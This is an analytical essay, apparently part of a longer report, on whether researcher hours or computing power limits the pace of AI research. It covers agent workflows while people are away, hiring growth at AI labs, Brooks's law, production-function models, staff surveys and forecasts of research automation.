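A lab can keep a project moving while it waits for a researcher's decision by starting the likely next experiments in advance. If a result suggests three possible follow-ups, for example, agents could start all three immediately and cancel the unwanted ones once the researcher has decided. If the researcher's choice is among the three 80% of the time, the average loop falls from 6.5 hours to 4.9, and the cancelled runs raise computing use by about 80%.

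Guessing ahead wastes more runs as the wait gets longer. A 15-hour night has time for three rounds of experiments, but covering every combination of choices would take 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 runs, of which the researcher would have wanted three. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied a similar choice for the US Air Force and developed the idea that competing projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. By the same reasoning, guessing ahead is practical for small models but not for large training runs.

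Agents can also choose the next experiment themselves and go on for days, without a researcher present for each iteration. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) draws on twelve weeks of automated research on two systems and concludes that it "replaces the researcher's weekends". A wasted iteration could take hours and cost hundreds of dollars, so the set-up checked each experiment before it ran and changed direction when progress stalled. On one system, agents needed more than 150 iterations to establish that two goals conflicted by design. A person then found a way around the conflict that, according to the paper, the agent could never have proposed.

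In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people intervened only a few times in a research programme that lasted several weeks. Left largely alone, the agent became more risk-averse after failures. The programme entered a second phase when people gave the agent access to the research literature, allowed it to edit code and encouraged it to look for new mechanisms. They made these changes together in a single run, so the effect of each is unknown, but a few human decisions may have had a large effect.

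If a lab has many projects, its agents can work on one while another waits. *Agon* (2026), which describes a system for running many lines of research at once, points out that something then has to decide which line should advance, which result needs criticism and which line should stop. If people make those choices, the lab keeps its agents busy but gives those people more to decide.

Advance approval lets a researcher make a decision before any work is waiting for it. Before going home, a researcher could allow agents to run any follow-up that needs fewer than 100 chip-hours and tell them to stop if scores fall twice in a row. This works for results that the researcher foresaw. Agents still have to wait until morning if a result is unexpected or if company policy requires a person to approve the next step at the time.

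With default decisions, an agent announces its next step and goes ahead unless somebody objects within, say, an hour. The lab spends less time waiting but wastes experiments when the default is wrong. If the default is right three times in four, three unsupervised steps in a row are all correct only 42% of the time. Silence may also mean either that the researcher agreed or that nobody read the message. Defaults are better suited to experiments that a lab can easily repeat than to a training run that occupies its chips for weeks.

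Round-the-clock shifts remove the overnight wait without leaving the decision to an agent. One project could then complete almost 26 loops a week instead of ten, or about 22 if each decision took an extra hour because the person on duty had to catch up. Covering every hour of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each. Four people running separate projects would complete 40 loops in total, but only ten on each project. Shifts make sense when one chain of results matters much more than the others, such as when a large training run is going wrong. They also require four people with the right judgement, and a lab may have only one or two who can make the hardest decisions.

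## How fast the companies can hire researchers

Once a lab has moved all the staff it can spare, it has to recruit if it wants to lead more projects or run shifts around the clock. Some models of AI research leave out recruitment by holding the number of researchers fixed, an assumption that is hard to reconcile with the companies' growth.

### Growth since 2023

In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter of the technology news site The Information. Both companies have kept growing at similar rates since.

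| Company | Start | Latest count | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 (January 2023) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 3-fold | 7.5 months |
| OpenAI | 375 (February 2023) | 4,500 (March 2026) | 2.2-fold | 10 months |

In Davidson's model, the research workforce grows by only 20–25% a year. That may still be about right for the whole field even if one company grows much faster, because a company can hire researchers from elsewhere in the field.

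OpenAI reportedly plans to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, citing the Financial Times, says this would mean adding about 12 people a day. That is about 17 per working day, plus replacements for anyone who leaves. OpenAI may have grown this fast before, since Palazzolo's organisation chart listed more than 3,000 employees in late November 2025 and roughly 4,500 four months later, an increase of up to 12 a day.

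At that pace OpenAI would have had about 5,900 employees by mid-July, when the chart still showed 4,500, a count that may have been outdated. In August, *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from the job-alert service FirstIn, counted 749 open positions, about two months of hiring at the planned rate. OpenAI was still recruiting on a large scale, but there is no good evidence that it was on schedule.

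Much of the planned growth was commercial. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links the hiring to Frontier, a platform for building agents into customers' work, and mentions specialists who would help companies use OpenAI's tools. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) also connects the plan to selling to businesses. None of these reports says how many of the new employees would be researchers. If a quarter of the 3,500 were, OpenAI would gain 875 researchers, and its research staff, estimated at 850 to 1,700, would grow by at least half.

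Technical staff accounted for a little over half of Anthropic's headcount growth between March 2025 and June 2026, by the rough estimates used earlier for its mix of jobs. Their number grew about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the rest of the company. Some of them build products or data centres rather than do research. Anthropic told investors that it had limited experience running large data-centre projects and would need to hire people who had it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). Anthropic's research staff has probably at least doubled each year, but may not have tripled.

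### From vacancy to full output

A new researcher counts toward headcount from the first day but takes longer to start producing work. The companies publish little about how long this takes, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Finding the right person can take a long time. FirstIn listed an alignment researcher position at OpenAI that had been open for two years, and one in robustness and safety training that had been open for more than three. These listings are weak evidence of a shortage, since a company may leave an advertisement up permanently and hire several people through it.

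A researcher who accepts an offer may not be able to start right away. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Britain enforces some, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year. Recruits from abroad may also need a visa.

The lab then has to decide what the new researcher may see. Researchers can't do much without access to unreleased models and past results, but these are also what a company least wants to leak. A lab that recruits from a rival also has to keep the rival's secrets out, or risk a lawsuit. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, accusing them of stealing trade secrets and luring away key staff, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026).

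The evidence on how long people take to reach full output is better, though it comes from software development. *Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) found that the number of tasks a developer completed each month levelled off within a few months on small and medium projects, but took up to a year on a large one. Adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising after three years. Coding agents have probably shortened the early part of this learning period, since a newcomer can ask an agent how the code works. They may help less with learning which past results colleagues trust and why.

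If recruiting takes three months and learning the job takes six to twelve, a lab gets a researcher's full output nine to fifteen months after it decides to hire.

### A company full of newcomers

Investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median tenure at Anthropic is nine months. EconoTimes notes that he based this on the company's age and growth, and that it isn't a company figure. If a company grows at a steady rate and nobody leaves, the median tenure equals the time it takes the staff to double, because half of them joined during the last doubling. Anthropic's growth since the end of 2024 implies a doubling time of about eight and a half months, which makes the estimate plausible. Fast growth alone can produce a short median tenure, so the estimate doesn't suggest that people leave quickly.

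When a lab grows quickly, many of its employees are still learning. Suppose a lab triples its staff every year and each new hire's output rises steadily from zero to full over six months. At any time, 42% of the staff are in their first six months, and the lab gets 77% of the work that the same number of fully trained people would do. If learning takes a year, the lab gets 61%.

These losses don't slow the growth of the lab's work, because they stay at the same percentage as the lab expands. If new researchers take six months to learn the job, output still triples every year but lags headcount by about three months.

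The stock market listing could make the shortage of experienced colleagues worse. Kedrosky points out that early employees may hold shares they got when the price was far lower. Once they can sell, some will be able to afford to leave, and they are the best placed to train newcomers.

### Brooks's law

New staff also take up the time of people who already know the work. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

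In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain and five people have one month left, so they still miss the deadline.

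Training the new people would not by itself make this project finish later than if the manager had added no one. The original three people would need another three months to finish the remaining nine person-months of work, for a total of five months, while the team of five would finish after about 4.4 months. Brooks's stronger conclusion, that adding people makes a late project later, depends on other sources of delay. The manager has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what the team has already done, and more people have to keep each other informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and twenty form 190. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

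It applies best to a lab that has a training run in trouble and a few weeks to fix it, where new recruits would probably slow the work. A lab hiring for next year has time to make up for the hours spent training them. If every newcomer in the tripling lab takes up a tenth of an experienced colleague's time for six months, this uses about 4% of all staff hours and lowers the lab's output from 77% to 73% of the fully trained level.

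Anthropic can divide much of its research into separate projects, which reduces how much researchers need to coordinate. Coordination is harder to avoid where everyone depends on the same thing, such as the code for the next large model.

### Where more researchers could come from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have perhaps 3,500 to 6,500 people in AI research. To double that number in a year, they would have to hire that many more.

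New doctoral graduates in AI could fill only a small part of the gap. Stanford's *AI Index* reports that about 19% of new computer science doctorates from American universities in 2021 were in AI. With roughly 2,000 computer science doctorates a year, that is about 400 people. The number has probably risen since, and other departments and countries also train AI researchers. But a doctorate takes five years or more, so most students who chose the field because of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, will graduate in 2028 or later.

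Physicists and mathematicians are a larger source. American universities award roughly 4,000 doctorates a year in the two subjects, and many of these graduates can already program and analyse experiments. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist. OpenAI's residency for people from other fields has lasted six months, which suggests the company thinks a capable scientist can learn the basics of AI research in about that time. That is unlikely to be long enough to learn how to choose which large training run to attempt.

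Universities have fewer researchers left for companies to hire. The *AI Index* found that 71% of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% went into academia. Hiring the academic group too would have increased companies' intake of new graduates by less than a third. Companies can also recruit professors, but that leaves fewer people to train the next group of students.

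Immigration rules affect how many foreign researchers American labs can hire. Anthropic listed immigration restrictions as a risk in its registration filing, and in 2023 it told the US government that a domestic shortage of AI experts and the limits of the H-1B visa made them hard to hire. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions. One judge upheld the fee, but a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in late October that court orders still blocked collection of the fee while the government appealed. The administration has also proposed a second fee of $103,265 on top of the first.

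Both fees together would equal about 16% of what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year. A leading lab would probably pay that for a researcher it badly wanted. The annual limit on H-1B visas is harder to overcome with money, because most companies have to enter a lottery for them and a candidate who loses may wait another year. Exceptional researchers can apply for the O-1 visa, which has no annual limit. The companies can also employ people in their foreign offices, so tighter rules may reduce the number of researchers in the United States more than the number the companies employ.

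### Poaching and buying start-ups

The quickest way to get an experienced researcher is to hire one from another lab, but this doesn't increase the number of people in the industry. Anthropic hired Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, who now works on computing there (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). OpenAI hired a prominent researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). Meta hired three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, according to 凤凰网.

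When researchers change companies, the industry loses a little of their time, because they have to learn a new codebase and a new set of past experiments. If one researcher in ten moves each year, and each loses three months' work while settling in, the industry loses 2.5% of its research hours. It may get some of this back if people move to labs where they are more useful, or if they spread methods their old employer had kept secret.

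Andrej Karpathy left an education start-up for Anthropic in May 2026 because he wanted to return to research. He is building a team at Anthropic to work on the earliest stage of Claude's training. Recruits like Karpathy increase the total number of researchers at the leading labs, but few people outside those labs have comparable experience.

Companies can also buy whole teams. According to Tetley, OpenAI bought Neptune, which made software for tracking training experiments, and in March 2026 it agreed to buy the AI security start-up Promptfoo and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Members of such a team already know how to work together, which avoids some of the delays that Brooks described. But a purchase adds to the world's supply of AI researchers only if the team wasn't already contributing to AI research. Neptune's staff were already building tools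 that other companies used in their research.

### Staff and agents over 18 months

A lab can expand the work of its agents much faster than it can hire researchers. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day on average, while some use more than $7,000. If the company has the computing power, a researcher can go from the average to the higher figure in a day, because adding agents involves no interviews or notice periods.

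Anthropic's ratio of agent hours to human hours passed 1 in March 2026 and doubled at least every two months from then until August. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, dates this crossing to May, perhaps because it counts only the agents that employees direct. The later date would imply even faster growth. OpenAI's ratio doubled about every three months between August and November.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and it starts at Anthropic's ratio of 6 to 1. Its research staff doubles every year, and its agent hours double every three months.

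| Month | Researchers | Human hours a week | Agent hours a week | Agent hours per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 6 |
| 6 | 1,410 | 57,000 | 960,000 | 17 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 3.8 million | 48 |
| 18 | 2,830 | 113,000 | 15.4 million | 136 |

The lab has nearly tripled its research staff, yet each hour of human work now has to be combined with 23 times as much agent work as before. If the lab had hired nobody, the ratio of agent work to human work would be 384. If it had tripled its staff every year, as Anthropic has, the ratio would still be 74. To keep the ratio at 6, the lab would need 64,000 researchers.

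This result depends more on how fast agent hours grow than on how fast the lab hires. If agent hours doubled only every six months, the ratio would reach 17 after 18 months. The faster case needs enough computing power to run about 91,000 agents day and night, and the lab may not have it.

### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Even a lab that could hire without limit would get less from each additional researcher. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones uses an equation of this form:

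new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge, and δ sets the overall scale. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people search at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before because some of them repeat each other's work.

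If λ is 0.5, a lab that grows from 1,000 researchers to 3,000 raises its output of ideas by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. To double its original output, it would need 4,000 researchers, which takes 15 months if the staff triples every year and two years if it doubles. If λ is 0.75, tripling the staff raises output by a factor of 2.3. Economists have no reliable value of λ for AI research. The returns could also fall faster than the equation implies if the lab hires the best candidates first.

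Agents duplicate work too. At a λ of 0.5, the 64-fold rise in agent hours in the example would raise output on the tasks agents can do by a factor of 8. Staff growth over the same 18 months would raise output on human tasks by a factor of about 1.7.

Jones's equation also suggests that hiring helped sustain AI companies' past progress. When φ is below 1, as Jones argues it is, a research staff that grows by a steady percentage produces steady growth in knowledge in the long run, while a fixed staff produces growth that slows down. Anthropic's staff was tripling every year well before agents did much of its research. If it stopped hiring, agents would have to make up for the missing staff growth before they could speed up progress. A model that holds the number of researchers fixed and adds agents leaves out this earlier source of growth.

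Treating the number of researchers as fixed is a fair simplification over three months but not over three years. Suppose a lab sets out to add 19% to its research staff in three months, the rate of a company that doubles yearly, and can find the people immediately. If new hires need six months to reach full output, they will add only about 5% to the lab's work by the end of the three months, while agent hours could double. Over three years, the same rate of hiring would multiply the staff by eight. But the number of people who can plan a large training run will grow more slowly, because new hires need years to learn how.

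## Whether human hours or computing power is the tighter limit

The most serious objection to the claim that human hours set the pace of AI research is that more researchers speed it up only if they have chips to run their experiments on. Finding out whether a new training method helps requires training a model with it, which takes computing power. If a lab's chips are already busy, extra labour, whether human or AI, mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

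*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) examines what limits Anthropic's recent research acceleration. Agents can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but testing the idea still takes time on a cluster, so as labour gets faster, progress depends more on hardware and on checking results.

Anthropic partly agrees with the objection. It says large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets the results. It also says a shortage of computing power or energy could stall AI progress, though it considers a stall unlikely. But an essential input isn't always the one in shortest supply. A bakery needs flour, but if it has a full storeroom and only one baker, buying more flour won't increase the amount of bread it makes.

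### How much labour can add when chips are fixed

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the objection into a formula. It has the same form as the task model, with labour and computing power as the two inputs:

pace of progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

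Labour includes the work of AI agents as well as people. Both inputs and the pace start at 1. If computing power stays at 1 while labour grows, the formula gives these results:

| ρ | Pace with 4 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 2 | 30 | no ceiling |

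Epoch AI, whose researchers have pressed the objection, used an example value of −0.4 from a study of American factories. At that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. The factory studies cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer or faster ones. Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, whereas a washing-machine factory can't get more out of its machines in this way.

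A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those because companies keep training larger models. According to Forethought, the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is a good reply, though research staff also grew enormously over those years and may have made up for the loss. The choice between counting raw computing power and counting these large experiments also explains why estimates based on AI companies' own spending disagree so much. Labour seems to replace computing power easily under the first measure and hardly at all under the second.

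With four times the labour, ρ hardly matters, since the pace is between 1.6 and 2 in every row. The dispute is mostly about what happens after labour has grown a hundredfold or more.

### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to suppose that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times as much labour, while computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

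Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that tasks were already queuing for chips. Their estimates of overall progress varied widely:

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
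| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

The fourth researcher expected a tenfold speed-up for the first three years' worth of progress and a smaller one after that. The fifth expected a threefold speed-up at first and a larger one later. In the formula above, speed-ups of 2 to 20 times correspond to values of ρ from −1 to about −0.07, so the interviews don't narrow the dispute much.

The researchers disagreed most about how much more they could get from the same chips through careful thought. One expected that allocating people and chips better would speed up a project by 5%, while another guessed a factor of 10 to 100. They also described research that needs few chips. Coding time tends to limit small experiments, and one researcher said that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) is limited more by a shortage of talent than of chips. But small experiments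 can give misleading results. For example, training on human ratings improved GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

These interviews are reasonable evidence that chips would limit research after full automation, but weak evidence about partial automation, because almost any input will run short if the other one grows 900-fold. The scenario also assumed that the copies came with their own computing power, whereas a real lab has to run its agents on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

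### Why companies did not hire more engineers

One argument that computing power is the tighter limit is based on revealed preference, the economic method of inferring what people need from what they buy. Leading AI companies have had billions of dollars to spend for several years, and the world has plenty of competent software engineers. If a shortage of engineering hours had been holding research back, the companies could have hired many thousands more engineers. Instead, they spent much more on chips, and Anthropic alone has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. On this argument, engineering hours were never scarce, so agents that supply more of them can't speed up research much.

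A third of Anthropic's machine learning managers say AI has led them to hire less, which fits the argument but shows at most that ordinary engineering hours were plentiful. The scarce hours may be those of the few people who can tell which idea deserves a large training run, and no company can hire thousands of them. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the average one. If that is even roughly right, labs with better researchers could get much more out of the chips they have.

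When chips are scarce, good judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable. A request for more chips and a request for better people may therefore both be responses to the same queue of experiments.

Hired engineers are also not equivalent to agents, since new hires take months to become productive and mostly can't shorten a chain of dependent experiments. A company with good reasons not to hire 5,000 more engineers could therefore still gain a lot from agents that do engineering.

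A large computing budget is weaker evidence than it seems that computing power is the tighter limit, because much of that computing will serve customers and a company may spend heavily on chips simply because they are expensive.

### A "massive binding constraint"

Not all researchers at AI companies think computing power is the main limit. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. A research scientist at one of the leading companies called human time "one massive binding constraint" on current progress, but expected it to "drop out" once models became good enough at evaluating and ranking their own answers.

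Interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, and data in 5. The interviewers had asked where the constraints on automated research might lie, so these mentions don't show that interviewees thought computing power was a tighter limit than human time. Some who mentioned computing power saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

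The two positions concern different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. The research scientist was talking about conditions at the time, when people still had to judge results. People who worry about chips are often thinking about a time when AI can judge results too.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. People at the companies said they had often seen sceptical predictions fail. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The study doesn't establish who is right or how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, many came through personal networks or recommendations, and one person developed the categories for sorting their answers.

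### Adding 10% of each

A more direct way to find the limiting input is to compare how much faster a lab would progress with 10% more staff and with 10% more computing power. The input that would speed up progress more is the tighter limit.

Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Here 10% more labour speeds up progress by 5.4%, and 10% more computing power by 4.4%. Neither input is much scarcer than the other. But this formula would give the same two percentages for a lab with one researcher and a million chips, so it can't detect a shortage. A version with equal weights and ρ = −1 can:

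| Situation | Gain from 10% more labour | Gain from 10% more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Agents make labour 4 times as plentiful | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| The lab then gets 10 times the computing power | 6.9% | 2.7% |

The answer also depends on whom the lab hires. Hiring 10% more engineers might barely help a lab that would benefit greatly from 10% more people who can interpret experiments.

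Research spending roughly shows which input is the tighter limit if a company can buy as much of each as it likes at a steady price. Such a company should keep buying chips and hiring people until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research. The gain from 10% more of an input is then proportional to that input's share of the research budget. If chips took 60% of the budget and staff 40%, 10% more chips would add about 6% to research output and 10% more staff about 4%. The rule fails in the cases that matter here, when a company cannot get more of an input at the going price, for instance because its chips arrive a year late or only a few hundred people can do the job. The input's budget share then understates how much research more of it would add.

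A lab could test which limit is tighter by giving some teams more people and others more chips. However, a difference of a few percentage points would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in research, and new staff take months to become useful, while chips can help within a day. Larger changes over a longer period would be easier to interpret. A lab could also record how long planned experiments wait for chips and how long finished ones wait for review. If the queue for chips keeps growing and no finished experiments are waiting, more people are unlikely to help unless they are better at deciding which experiments to drop.

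Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for tracking research automation. Several would help with this question:

- how researchers divide their time, as recorded by software;
- the number and seniority of researchers on each team;
- how a company divides its computing power between training, experiments, its own agents and customers;
- the share of research spending that goes to computing power.

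None of these measures compares the gain from more staff with the gain from more chips. Each is also ambiguous on its own. For example, the share of spending on computing could rise because agents are replacing people, because the company is training a larger model or because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues also warn that one remaining human activity could hold back research that AI has otherwise automated. If AI then took over that activity, progress could speed up dramatically with little change in the measures. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its computing power, but this doesn't show how much research would gain from a little more.

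### Four times the output, twice the progress

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Yet in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

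Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a later METR estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

Fourfold output is consistent with doubled progress. With fixed computing power, four times the labour gives 1.6 to 2 times the progress in the first table and 2.1 times in Greenblatt's formula. The comparisons also have different baselines. The poll asked people to imagine working without AI, whereas METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, already included a good deal of AI help. A researcher who produces four times as many experiments and charts also may not make four times as many discoveries.

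The fourfold estimate is probably also too high. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to distrust surveys. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for this reason, and for its sample size and question framing.

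A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), measured people's results instead of asking how productive they felt. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, the kind of task agents do best. It compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, and it measures hours of human work rather than research progress.

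Even with a reliable figure for labour, we would not know how much chips contributed to the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain it. Tadepalli points out that this does not cover the chips used for experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, their company has a strong reason to double the computing power for their experiments. If it did, Greenblatt's formula would attribute 55% of the combined gain to AI and 45% to the extra chips, so AI's share of the whole acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%.

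METR expected no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply assign more chips to research, and a company in that position would reach the limits of its people first. Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's research chips, so this is an inference from what a sensible company would do. The summary notes that it also assumes extra chips cost no more than the first ones. The summary quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. If the quotation is accurate, both limits were present at once.

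### Why the answer changes

Whether human hours or computing power is the tighter limit depends on the task. A full-size training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and more staff would hardly shorten it. When a ten-minute experiment gives a puzzling result, somebody has to explain it, and more chips may not help. For tasks between these extremes, a lab can often use more computing power to repeat an experiment many times, or more of its researchers' time to decide which experiment to run.

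Which limit is tighter also depends on the lab. A lab with many good researchers and few chips will reject promising experiments, while one that has just opened a large data centre may struggle to find enough experiments worth running. Customer demand for a popular new product can also leave researchers short of chips, even though the company owns as many as before. In 10 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described a choice between using limited computing power for research and selling access to it.

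Within one lab, the tighter limit can alternate between human hours and computing power because the inputs grow at different times. Staff numbers rise fairly steadily, but computing power jumps when a data centre opens, and agents' abilities jump when a new model arrives. If better agents produce more good experiments than the chips can run, computing power is the tighter limit until the next data centre opens. The lab may then be able to run more experiments than its senior researchers can choose and interpret. If its next model can do some of that judging, computing power becomes the tighter limit again, so researchers at the same lab could correctly give opposite answers six months apart.

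## How long the human limit would last

Human hours could stop limiting AI research in two ways. AI could take over the last tasks that need people, which would be full automation. Or the human part of the work could shrink until another input, most likely computing power, became the limit. In the second case, people would still do necessary work, but adding more of them would not speed up research.

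### A shrinking share of the work

Suppose a project needs a fixed amount of every task, agent work is unlimited, and staff move freely to whatever tasks remain. If people have to do 40% of the original work, research can go at most 2.5 times as fast as before (1/0.4). Now suppose the human share halves every year, the number of staff stays the same, and the lab's chips limit research to 8 times its original speed.

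| Year | Human share | Speed that human hours allow | Actual speed | Staff hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Human hours stop limiting the pace of research after about 20 months, when the human share falls below 12.5%. By the third year, the lab could do the same research with fewer than half its staff.

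Heavy spending on chips can prolong the period in which human hours are the limit. If computing power and the research speed it allows both grow 2.6-fold a year, human hours remain the limit indefinitely, because the research speed they allow only doubles each year. If the research staff also doubles every year, the speed that human hours allow rises fourfold a year, and computing power becomes the tighter limit after about 2.7 years.

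A share that halves every year never reaches zero. It can reach zero if each halving comes sooner than the last:

| Time each halving takes | Share falls to 12.5% | Share falls to 5% | Share reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 16 months | 21 months | 2 years |
| Always one year | 20 months | 3 years | never |
| Twice as long as the one before | 28 months | 7 years | never |

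With chips that allow an eightfold speed-up, human hours stop being the tighter limit after 16 to 28 months in all three cases. Full automation arrives after two years in one case and never in the others. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how long human hours will be the tighter limit but disagree on whether AI will ever fully automate research.

### From automated coding to automated taste

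*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a detailed forecast of this interval by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires research taste. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes all human researchers obsolete.
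3. AI improves itself without needing people.

The human limit ends by the end of the second stage. It could end earlier if the company runs short of computing power for experiments, which the model includes as a separate input.

The December version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extending the trend in AI models' "time horizon", which METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters then adjusted for changes in the growth of computing power and staff, and for the help AI already gives to research.

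The model combines the coding work of people and agents with a ρ of about −2. At that value, automating 80% of coding and moving all the people to the remaining 20% could multiply coding output by about 11. After coding is fully automated, the speed of the second stage depends mostly on how good AI's research taste already is, how fast it improves and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows the work.

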